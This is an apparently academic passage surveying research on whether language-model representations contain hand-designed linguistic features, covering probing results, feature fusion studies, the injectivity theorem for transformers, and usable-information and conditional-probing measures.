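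Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, also used probes to find a weakness and then tried to repair it. They studied predicate-argument structure, or who does what to whom. They represented it with semantic dependencies, a graph of labelled links between words. The graph resembles a dependency parse but leaves out words with little meaning of their own. In a sentence about a technique that is impossible to apply to crops, it links *apply* directly to *technique* and *crops*.

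Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover these graphs from frozen RoBERTa, a retrained and improved version of BERT. For comparison, they trained a full parser that could use nonlinear layers and fine-tune RoBERTa's weights. They repeated the comparison for ordinary syntactic dependencies.

| Measure | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Links correct, linear probe | 81.7 | 70.7 |
| Links correct, full parser | 95.2 | 94.2 |
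| Whole sentences correct, linear probe | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| Whole sentences correct, full parser | 50.3% | 48.5% |

The full parser did almost equally well on both tasks, but the probe scored 13.5 points lower than the parser on syntax and 23.5 points lower on semantics. BERT and the larger version of RoBERTa showed the same pattern. The larger RoBERTa's probes were slightly worse than the smaller version's on both tasks.

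These results measure how easily a probe can extract the information, so they do not show that RoBERTa lacks it. After fine-tuning on about 34,000 annotated sentences, the same model recovers semantic links very well. Part of the difference between syntax and semantics may come from how the researchers turned the probe's scores into a graph. For syntax, they used an algorithm that finds the best complete tree, which can correct a bad local guess. For semantics, they accepted or rejected each link separately. The tree algorithm has more errors to correct in a weak probe than in a strong parser, so it would have narrowed the gap between them for syntax.

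To add the missing structure, Wu and colleagues' method, SIFT, runs an external parser on each input, then passes the resulting graph and RoBERTa's vectors through a network that updates each word's vector using the words linked to it in the graph. They tested SIFT on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, leaving out one that is awkward to score. With the smaller RoBERTa, the average score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, and every task improved at least slightly. The larger RoBERTa's average also rose by 0.6 points.

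The average gain is modest, and only part of it is due to semantics. A control version that used syntactic parses achieved half the improvement, averaging 86.7. The largest accuracy gain was on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. SIFT raised accuracy from 79.0 to 81.0, but the syntactic version reached 80.9. The two-point gain also amounts to only five or six examples in RTE's development set. Wu and colleagues report results only on development sets, and SIFT has more settings to tune than plain RoBERTa.

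More specific tests give better evidence that the graphs work as intended. HANS uses sentence pairs to detect models that predict that one sentence implies another whenever they share the same words. For example, *The judge by the actor stopped the banker* does not imply that the actor stopped the banker. On pairs like this, SIFT raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0%. On another diagnostic set, it did better than RoBERTa on predicate-argument structure and logic, but worse on word meaning and world knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect, since the graphs record only structure.

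The most informative result comes from shrinking the training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on all or part of MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first.

| Training pairs | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with semantic graphs | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 392,000 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 2% |
| 1,963 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 6% |
| 785 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 8% |
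| 392 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 6% |

The graphs add almost nothing with the full dataset, but they add about two points with a few hundred or a few thousand training pairs. These figures are averages over three runs, and individual runs are erratic when the training set is small, so the exact figures in the bottom rows are somewhat uncertain.

Wu and colleagues also trained SIFT-Light, which uses the graphs during fine-tuning and discards them afterwards. At test time it is an ordinary RoBERTa with an ordinary classifier, but it still averaged 86.7 on GLUE, an improvement half as large as SIFT's. RoBERTa's own vectors can evidently carry some of the useful information if something guides fine-tuning towards it.

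The study is limited evidence for hand-designed features in general. A semantic graph is much richer than a word count, and the parser that produces it was trained on human annotations. SIFT therefore gives RoBERTa the benefit of a second labelled dataset, which a feature like average sentence length cannot provide.

### Essay scoring with large language models

Essay scoring has long used hand-designed features because simple counts predict grades well. In 2020, Masaki Uto and colleagues combined such features with neural essay scorers trained on graded essays. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, tried the same idea on large language models without further training, by writing the feature values into the prompt.

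They used ten features, including counts of words, distinct words, sentences, nouns and long words. They tested two models from 2023, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, on ASAP, a set of nearly 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, divided into eight subsets by assignment. They measured agreement between the model and human graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

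| Model | Features in the prompt | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.454 |
| Mistral 7B | Number of different words | 0.458 |
| Mistral 7B | Three features | 0.461 |
| Mistral 7B | Ten features | 0.492 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.499 |
| GPT-4 | Ten features | 0.488 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on graded essays | None | 0.545 |

Mistral improved and GPT-4 got slightly worse. About 94% of Mistral's improvement came from two of the eight subsets, where agreement rose from 0.254 to 0.423 and from 0.388 to 0.508. Mistral got worse on three others. On ELLIPSE, a separate collection of essays by English learners, its agreement rose from 0.454 to 0.468 with ten features and to 0.481 with three.

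The prompt included both the numbers and a statement that studies had found these features to be "highly, positively correlated with the grade of the essay". That statement is information about graders, which no representation of the essay could contain. All ten features are counts that tend to grow with length, so the statement is in effect an instruction to give longer essays higher marks. Hou and colleagues did not test the numbers and the statement separately. Mistral may well have been unable to count the words in an essay accurately, but it may equally have estimated the length well and lacked the information that graders rewarded it.

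The grade a model writes is also a poor measure of the information in its vectors. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on frozen language models to predict grades for the same ASAP essays, and tested each probe on an assignment absent from its training data. A probe on Llama 2, a model of about Mistral's size and age, reached an agreement of 0.698 on overall grades. Earlier systems that used hand-designed features scored 0.657 and 0.674.

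Chi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention steps, and reported the probe that did best on the test essays. They accept that this rules out a fair comparison with the earlier systems. Their probes were also trained on graded essays, while Mistral was given none. Even so, the gap between 0.698 and Mistral's 0.492 is large enough to suggest that prompted models encode much about an essay's quality that their grades don't reflect. If so, features in a prompt may improve the grade without adding information the model doesn't already encode. Adding designed features to the probes would have tested this more directly, but Chi and colleagues did not do so.

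### Learning from few examples

None of these three studies shows that a pretrained model lacks the information in a designed feature. A model could in principle work out the word list, the semantic graph and the word count from the text. A more defensible version of the view is that a designed feature supplies a quantity that the classifier would otherwise have to learn from few examples. Someone who adds a count of picture-related words has already decided which words to group and that they should be added up, so the classifier has one weight to learn instead of dozens. The MNLI results fit this account well, because the same graphs that helped with 392 training pairs did almost nothing with 392,000.

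The results in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* also fit this view. The paper uses human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, of 91 machine-written summaries and 106 machine translations. With so little data, a linear regression on 20 selected features had a typical error of 0.89 on the summaries, close to the 0.84 of the best fine-tuned language model. The better of two ways of combining the features with the model cut the model's error by 2% on summaries and 5% on translations.

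Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with the features. On summaries, the best combination was an SVM trained on six-sevenths of the texts, while the fine-tuned model it was compared with was trained on five-sevenths and used another seventh only to decide when to stop. The researchers did not report results for an SVM trained on the model's vector alone. The result on translations is cleaner, because the best combination was a language model fine-tuned together with the features on the same data as the model it was compared with. Neither combination helped with overall ratings of translations by newer language models. When the researchers enlarged the set of summaries from 91 to 168, the benefit grew from 2% to 5%, although the explanation based on few examples predicts that it should shrink. The added summaries came from different systems, which may have made the larger set harder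 to learn from.

### Features that draw on outside resources

Features that draw on outside resources, such as word pronunciations or phrase frequencies in a huge collection of books, are more likely to add information.

In *LLMs Know More Than Words*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and three related models to tell two genres apart, using about 45,000 sentences of poetry, drama and fiction in six languages from Project Gutenberg. They then repeated the training with one of three features added to each sentence: its tree depth (with the ratio of depth to length), its number of metaphors, or its metre, written as a sequence of stressed and unstressed syllables.

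Tree depth and metaphor counts helped little. The researchers suggest that the models already pick up syntax from the raw sentences, which is the subset view. The metaphor count was unlikely to add anything, since it is itself the output of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. When BERT separated poetry from novels, adding tree depth raised its average F1 on novels from 0.76 to 0.81, but the whole gain comes from French, where the original model had failed, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.40 on a two-class task. In the other five languages, every score for that pair stayed the same or fell.

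Metre gave the best results of the three. It raised RoBERTa's F1 on drama from 0.69 to 0.73 when the alternative was poetry, and DistilBERT's on novels from 0.78 to 0.81. BERT's larger gains with metre are less reliable because they start from the same failed French model. No feature helped the models tell novels from drama, where metre should be of little use, and metre lowered RoBERTa's F1 on drama in that task by five points. Shi and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each model, so the smaller changes could be noise. Still, it is plausible that metre is harder than syntax for a model to learn from spelling alone.

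It is less clear whether the frequency of phrases adds information. In *Predicting Contextual Informativeness for Vocabulary Learning using Deep Learning*, Wu and Kapelner (2026) wanted to find passages that help students work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word. They had ten people rate each of 67,807 short passages and fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to predict the average rating. Adding 615 hand-designed features raised the share of variation the model explained from 38% to 42% on words absent from its training data. An earlier model that used only hand-designed features had explained 18%.

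A shortage of training examples is very unlikely to explain this result. Wu and Kapelner guess that phrase frequencies from Google Books made the difference. They argue that a language model trains on short stretches of text and so cannot learn statistics about English as a whole. That argument is doubtful for single words, since a model trained to predict the next word trillions of times should learn which words are common, but it is more convincing for rare phrases. Wu and Kapelner did not test the frequency features separately from the rest, so the question remains open.

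The features also made less difference to the task itself, which is to choose good passages and reject misleading ones. At the strictness Wu and Kapelner use for comparison, adding the features raised the ratio of good passages to misleading ones from 407 to 440. The model accepted 23 misleading passages among roughly 10,800 without the features, and 21 among roughly 10,700 with them. Over the full range of strictness, the model with features scored slightly lower, at 301 against 308. Wu and Kapelner concluded that the features are probably not worth computing in a working system.

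## The view that the question depends on what "contain" means

Hou and colleagues added ten counts to Mistral's prompts, all taken from essays that the model had already received in full. The model's vectors contained those counts if "contain" means that the counts follow from the vectors, but perhaps not if it means that a simple classifier, or the model itself, could work them out. Researchers who stress this distinction hold that almost every hand-designed feature is in the vector in the first sense, which they consider too weak to be useful, and that the important question is which functions can extract it.

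### Why containment in principle is nearly automatic

Let x be a text, φ(x) its vector and f the rule for a hand-designed feature. Suppose no two texts share a vector. Each vector then belongs to exactly one text, so a function φ⁻¹ leads from the vector back to the text, and

f(x) = f(φ⁻¹(φ(x)))

One can recover the noun count of *The old dog chased the cat that stole the fish* from its vector by finding the sentence that has this vector and counting its nouns. The same method works for any feature computed from the text, so every such feature is also a function of the vector.

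Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, extended the argument to properties that no fixed rule computes, such as labels from human annotators. They used mutual information, which for a sentence S and a property T is

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows S. According to the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, computing something from S can never increase this quantity. Pimentel and colleagues applied the inequality twice, once to go from the sentence to BERT's vectors and once to go back:

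I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

If a sentence can be recovered from BERT's vectors, the vectors hold exactly as much information about its parts of speech, or any other property, as the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that searching for syntax in the vectors is, in this sense, "nonsensical", because the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

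This argument assumes that no two sentences share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild because there are far more possible real-valued vectors than sentences, and if vectors were assigned at random, the probability of two sentences sharing one would be zero. But BERT's vectors aren't random. Attention averages tokens and normalisation discards some of a vector's scale, so a network could conceivably give different sentences the same vector. A proof that this almost never happens came five years later, but for a different type of model.

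### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Decoder-only transformers are models such as GPT and Llama, in which each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The output here is the last token's state at the final layer, a vector the model uses to predict the next word.

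The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly near any point. This rules out functions with corners, but Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models and found that all use real-analytic activation functions.

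The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their vectors when the model has weights θ. Because h is built from real-analytic parts, it is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set as thin as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. Find one choice of weights for which h is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, weights that pass on only the last token's embedding and position will separate them. If they differ earlier, one attention head can focus almost entirely on the first mismatch. So h is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights have no chance of landing on the thin set where the two vectors coincide.
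3. Show that training cannot move the weights onto that set. A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it does not flatten a region with volume into a set without any, apart from exceptions that again have measure zero.

There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, and the union of finitely many thin sets is still thin, so the result holds for all pairs at once. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two words the same embedding.

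Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared all five billion pairs in each of six models, and found no collisions. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and at least 0.6 apart at the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They again found no collisions, including among the roughly 343 billion pairs this produced for Gemma 3-1B.

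Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in an average of 28 seconds. But SIPIT needs the state at every position. Their theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, so φ⁻¹ exists, but they leave open how to compute it efficiently.

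### Limits of the theorem

The proof treats weights and vectors as real numbers with unlimited decimal places, but computers round them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to every layer and to more training methods, but notes that it does not cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision updates. He also searched up to 100,000 texts and found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters, even after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits per number. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding weights is a milder change than rounding hidden states, because coarse weights can still produce finely graded hidden states.

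Rounding also makes some collisions unavoidable. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that a transformer with precision ε can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs, where an input is m vectors of d numbers, each with length at most r. A similar count applies to a single hidden state, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the state can encode at most about 3,900 arbitrary tokens. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a vector. Most of these would be nonsense, and real documents are far more predictable than random tokens, so the count doesn't show that any two real documents collide. For BERT-base, the count doesn't force any collisions, because its 512-token limit needs under 8,000 bits and its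 vector has over 24,000 at the usual 32 bits per number.

Repetitive text can cause trouble much sooner. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that the final states of a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated once more get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, were nearly indistinguishable at 16-bit precision after about 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed the effect. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because two states can differ by an amount too small for the computer to store. It matters here because length is a hand-designed feature and the only difference between such strings.

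The theorem does not cover BERT and other encoders, where each token's vector also depends on the tokens after it. It also does not cover the average of a text's token vectors, which many studies use. If each word had one fixed vector, *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* would have the same average. BERT's token vectors depend on context, so their averages would normally differ. The method of proof could probably be adapted to both cases, but this would first require showing that, for every pair of different texts, at least one choice of weights gives them different vectors.

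### What a vector can truly lack

If the model is injective, a feature can be missing from the vector only if two texts that give the model the same tokens can have different values of it. This happens in a few ways:

- **Text beyond the limit.** BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and software usually cuts off the rest. The vector cannot determine the word count of a 2,000-word essay, or whether its last paragraph has long sentences.
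- **Details that tokenisation removes.** The uncased version of BERT converts all text to lower case. The example sentence has a case-sensitive type-token ratio of 0.9, but the same sentence without its capital letter has a ratio of 0.8, and uncased BERT gives both the same vector.
- **Measurements from outside the text.** Two patients can say the same words with different pauses. A transcript that leaves out the pauses gives the model no way to tell the recordings apart.

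Presence requires so little that even features computed from word lists qualify. The list of ages at which people learn English words always assigns the same age to the same word, so the average age for a text is a function of the text, and therefore of its vector. That function can include the entire list, so the model need not have learned anything about when children acquire words.

The model does not need any training either. The second step of the proof applies to a network with random weights, whose vectors determine tree depth and noun count just as a pretrained model's do. So when researchers say that pretraining taught BERT syntax, they must mean something other than presence in this sense.

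### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that accounts for how hard information is to extract. Their opening example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it carries as much information about the sender's plans as the original text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it carries almost none for anyone else.

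Their measure starts with a family V of functions, such as all linear classifiers. Each function f in V takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible label y. The V-entropy is the lowest average cost that functions in the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

The cost is 0 bits when a function gives the correct label a probability of 1, 1 bit when it gives it a half, and 2 bits when it gives it a quarter. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for functions that receive no input. V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

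I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and so can the layers of a language model. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that a feature computed from a text can likewise carry more usable information than the text itself, because the feature makes existing information easier to use.

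When Y is a number and V consists of linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, V-information equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. The R² of a linear probe for noun count therefore measures usable information.

Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, which is that a function must be able to ignore its input. This guarantees that extra input never reduces usable information, though estimates from small datasets can still fall when input is added. Their bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family, so a flexible probe generally needs more data to give an equally reliable estimate.

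Pimentel and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained flexible probes to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT's vectors and from those of fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. Under their uniqueness assumption, BERT's vector identifies the word and so determines its fastText vector, so BERT cannot carry less information than fastText. Yet in Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible results to limited training data.

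### Conditional probing

Researchers often interpret a probe's score by subtracting the score of a simpler baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that the result can be negative even when a vector supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks. For example, a vector might encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it, as with *love*, which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on this vector would score worse than a baseline probe given only the word.

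Their solution is to give the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B and a block of zeros, and the other receives B and the representation φ(X). With log loss as the score, the improvement estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

Hewitt and colleagues tested this on the original ELMo, which has two contextual layers on top of an embedding layer that treats each word in isolation. They used linear probes, with the embedding layer as the baseline. The table gives usable information in bits.

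| Property | Layer 1, by subtraction | Layer 2, by subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (finer tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

By subtraction, the second layer seems to have a fifth less information about parts of speech than the first, but the conditional figures differ by a tenth or less. Much of the information lost between the layers is about the word itself, which the baseline already supplies.

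They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa's 12 layers. Subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech declines in the later layers, but the information that comes from context lasts much longer. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave similar results.

The sentiment row gives some idea of the measurement error. A probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the subtracted one. At layer 1 it is 0.01 bits lower, so differences of that size in the table mean little.

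Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, and criticised the randomised control tasks that favour simpler ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept their proof but draw the opposite lesson from it. A function that gives every sentence its own serial number preserves all the mutual information that BERT does, yet nobody would train a parser on serial numbers. They argue that if mutual information cannot distinguish the two, estimating it is not the purpose of probing.

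The two groups are closer than this suggests. Pimentel and colleagues also urged researchers to study "ease of extraction", and mentioned Xu and colleagues' work as a possible way to define it. Hewitt and colleagues decline to say which family V is correct. They recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory and treating it as a hypothesis about how the model stores information. The weak point of usable information as an answer to the subset question is that two researchers who choose different families can reach opposite conclusions from the same vectors.

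### Swapping the baseline and the representation

Conditional probing, as Hewitt and colleagues used it, measures what a representation adds to a simpler baseline. The subset claim concerns the reverse. If F is a set of hand-designed features, the relevant quantity is what F adds to the representation:

I_V(F → Y | φ(X)) = H_V(Y | φ(X)) − H_V(Y | φ(X), F)

If this is zero, the features are redundant for predicting Y with functions from V. Their information is a proper subset of the representation's for that purpose only if the representation also adds something to the features, meaning I_V(φ(X) → Y | F) is above zero.

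Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make a similar point about comparing two neural networks. Researchers often test whether a small translation layer can turn one network's vectors into vectors the other network's output layers can use. Success shows only that the first network has the information the second needs for that task. To show that both networks have the same information about the task, researchers must also translate in the other direction.

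Feature fusion estimates the right quantity, though usually in accuracy or F1 rather than bits. A feature swap does not estimate it, because no classifier in the swap receives both inputs.

A result of zero also applies only to the label tested and coarser versions of it. Almudévar and Ortega prove that, without limits on the functions, two representations that are interchangeable for a detailed task are also interchangeable for any coarser version of that task. For example, representations that are interchangeable for predicting an essay's exact grade are also interchangeable for predicting whether it passed. This does not extend to unrelated tasks, so a feature that is redundant for detecting translations may still help predict reading difficulty.

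One condition does guarantee redundancy for every task, at least for linear functions. Suppose a linear function recovers the features exactly, so that F = Aφ + b. Any linear score that uses both the vector and the features can then be rewritten to use only the vector:

w·φ + u·F = w·φ + u·(Aφ + b) = (w + Aᵀu)·φ + u·b

The right-hand side is another linear function of φ, so adding F cannot improve the best linear prediction of anything. Real probes are never this accurate, and a task could need the information they miss. The best linear function may also be hard to find with few training examples. V-information doesn't account for this difficulty, so a feature that adds zero bits in theory can still help a classifier trained on 91 summaries.

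### An example with two bits

Suppose a vector stores two independent bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The hand-designed feature is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The label Y equals the feature.

| a | b | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The vector determines the feature, so in principle the vector contains it. But a linear classifier cannot extract it. Such a classifier computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and turns it into a probability that Y is 1. To predict Y correctly, it would need low scores for the first and last rows and high scores for the two middle rows, but the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the classifier does best by giving every row a probability of a half. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as guessing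 without any input, so the vector provides it with 0 bits of usable information.

If the vector also includes the exclusive-or as a feature, the classifier can give a and b zero weight and the exclusive-or a large weight. This brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the feature adds 1 bit.

A small neural network doesn't need the help. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

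ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

equals the exclusive-or in all four rows. A network with these two hidden units predicts Y from the original vector, and the added feature gives it nothing new.

| Family V | Cost with the vector | Cost with the vector and the feature | Usable information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Networks with two hidden units | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

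A fusion experiment with a linear classifier would suggest that the vector lacks the feature, while one with a small network would suggest that the vector contains it. Both measurements would be correct. The result also depends on the score used. A linear rule that answers 1 whenever at least one bit is 1 is right in three rows out of four, so a study could report 75% accuracy even though there are 0 bits of usable information.

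Type-token ratio has the same structure. In a two-word text where each word is *yes* or *no*, each word can be stored as one bit. The text *yes no* has two different words out of two, a ratio of 1, and *yes yes* has one out of two, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is always (1 + the exclusive-or of the bits)/2, so a linear regression on the two bits explains none of its variation.

In longer texts, the ratio still depends on which words match, and an 80-word paragraph has 3,160 pairs to compare. A vector could record every word and leave these comparisons to the probe. A transformer can also make many of them in its layers and store a summary that a linear probe can use. Injectivity holds either way, so only an experiment can show which a given model does.

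### Four senses of "contain"

Researchers who say that a model contains a hand-designed feature F may mean any of four things.

| Sense | Condition |
|---|---|
| Presence | Some function, however complex, computes F from φ(X) |
| Accessibility | A function in a stated family V computes F from φ(X) |
| Redundancy for a task | I_V(F → Y \| φ(X)) = 0 for a stated label Y and family V |
| Use | Changing F inside φ(X) changes the model's output |

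Presence is close to guaranteed for anything computed from the tokens a model receives, within the limits of precision. The other three senses of "contain" need evidence. Accessibility comes in degrees, and researchers measure it with probes. In frozen RoBERTa, semantic links were less accessible to a linear probe than syntactic ones.

A feature can be redundant without being fully accessible. The linear probe on ordinary ELMo missed some of the chunk labels, yet adding chunk labels barely improved the parser. The missing labels may have been unnecessary for parsing, or the parser's extra layers may have recovered them. A feature unrelated to the label being predicted is also redundant, whether or not it is easy to compute from the vector.

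Whether a model uses a feature depends on the model itself, not on a classifier trained on its vectors. Suppose the later layers of a model respond only to bit a in the example above. The exclusive-or is present, and a small network can compute it, but the model does not use it. But flipping a would still change both the exclusive-or and the model's output. A convincing test of use must therefore change the feature while holding constant anything else the model might be responding to.

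Tests of whether a model uses information also depend on which family of maps is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a method that changes a network's internal state and checks whether the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm. The method needs a map between the network's numbers and the algorithm's variables, which researchers usually require to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. On a task of working out which of two named people receives something, they found maps that gave a perfect match even for language models with random weights. As the models were trained, simpler maps were enough to produce the match.

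## Which hand-designed features a probe can recover

Accessibility is the easiest of the four senses of "contain" to test, and researchers were probing for it before BERT. Three sets of tasks from 2018 and 2019 became standard. Their scores are hard to compare because the probes differ in strength and in the vectors they take as input.

Conneau and colleagues trained probes to predict ten properties of a sentence from a single vector for the whole sentence. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, trained probes to label one or two stretches of words in a sentence from the vectors of those words alone, with labels such as "noun phrase" or "subject". They called this edge probing. Both groups mainly used small neural networks as probes, so their scores don't show what a linear function could do. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and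 Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used linear probes on 17 tasks about single words and pairs of words.

### Length and word content

Conneau and colleagues probed encoders that are older than BERT. The table shows one of their stronger designs, a recurrent network that processes pretrained word vectors forwards and backwards through the sentence. The untrained version uses the same word vectors, but the network's weights are random. All figures are percentages correct.

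| Property | Guessing | Average of word vectors | Untrained network | Trained to predict the next sentence | Trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (6 bands) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 80.1 |
| Word content (1,000 words) | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 35.7 | 58.3 |
| Tree depth (8 depths) | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 44.6 | 51.7 |
| Top-level phrases (20 patterns) | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 81.9 |
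| Swapped neighbouring words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 89.1 |
| One word replaced by an odd one | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 75.4 |

Predicting the next sentence is the closest of these training tasks to language-model pretraining, yet the network trained on it beat the untrained network by more than 1.5 points on only two of the ten properties. Comparing the trained network only with guessing would make training seem to contribute far more.

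Probes can recover sentence length, at least to within a few words. The sentences have 5 to 28 words, so each length band covers about four lengths. A network trained to reproduce its input scored 99.1% on length. The translation network's length score fell during training, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that models lose this superficial information as they learn deeper properties. BERT seems to keep it, since a probe scored 93% even after BERT was fine-tuned on the Alzheimer's data.

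Probes recover word content less predictably. From the sentence vector of the network trained to reproduce its input, the probe identified the right word only 17.5% of the time. Reproducing the input requires the words, so the vector probably contained them in a form that the probe could not extract. Any feature that counts words from a list depends on this kind of information, and whether a probe can recover it from a sentence vector evidently depends on how the network was trained.

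### Parts of speech, phrases and dependencies

Liu and colleagues compared each model with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The table shows the score out of 100 for BERT-base's best layer on each of 13 of their tests.

| Property | GloVe | BERT-base | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.5 | 97.0 | 6 |
| Chunks | 62.3 | 92.6 | 7 |
| Named entities | 53.2 | 82.7 | 9 |
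| Phrase containing the word | 81.8 | 95.7 | 7 |
| Next phrase up | 54.0 | 81.0 | 8 |
| Next phrase above that | 41.2 | 66.7 | 8 |
| Whether a syntactic link joins two words | 74.1 | 88.8 | 9 |
| Type of syntactic link | 77.5 | 95.9 | 8 |
| Whether a semantic link joins two words | 68.9 | 86.7 | 9 |
| Type of semantic link | 71.8 | 93.2 | 8 |
| Conjuncts | 10.5 | 43.9 | 9 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.9 | 43.3 | 11 |
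| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 73.0 | 76.9 | 11 |

Probes recover part of speech most clearly. Most words usually take the same tag, so a probe on GloVe already does well, but one on BERT makes about two-thirds fewer errors and comes within a point of the best specialised tagger of the time. Probes can also recover chunks and the types of syntactic links.

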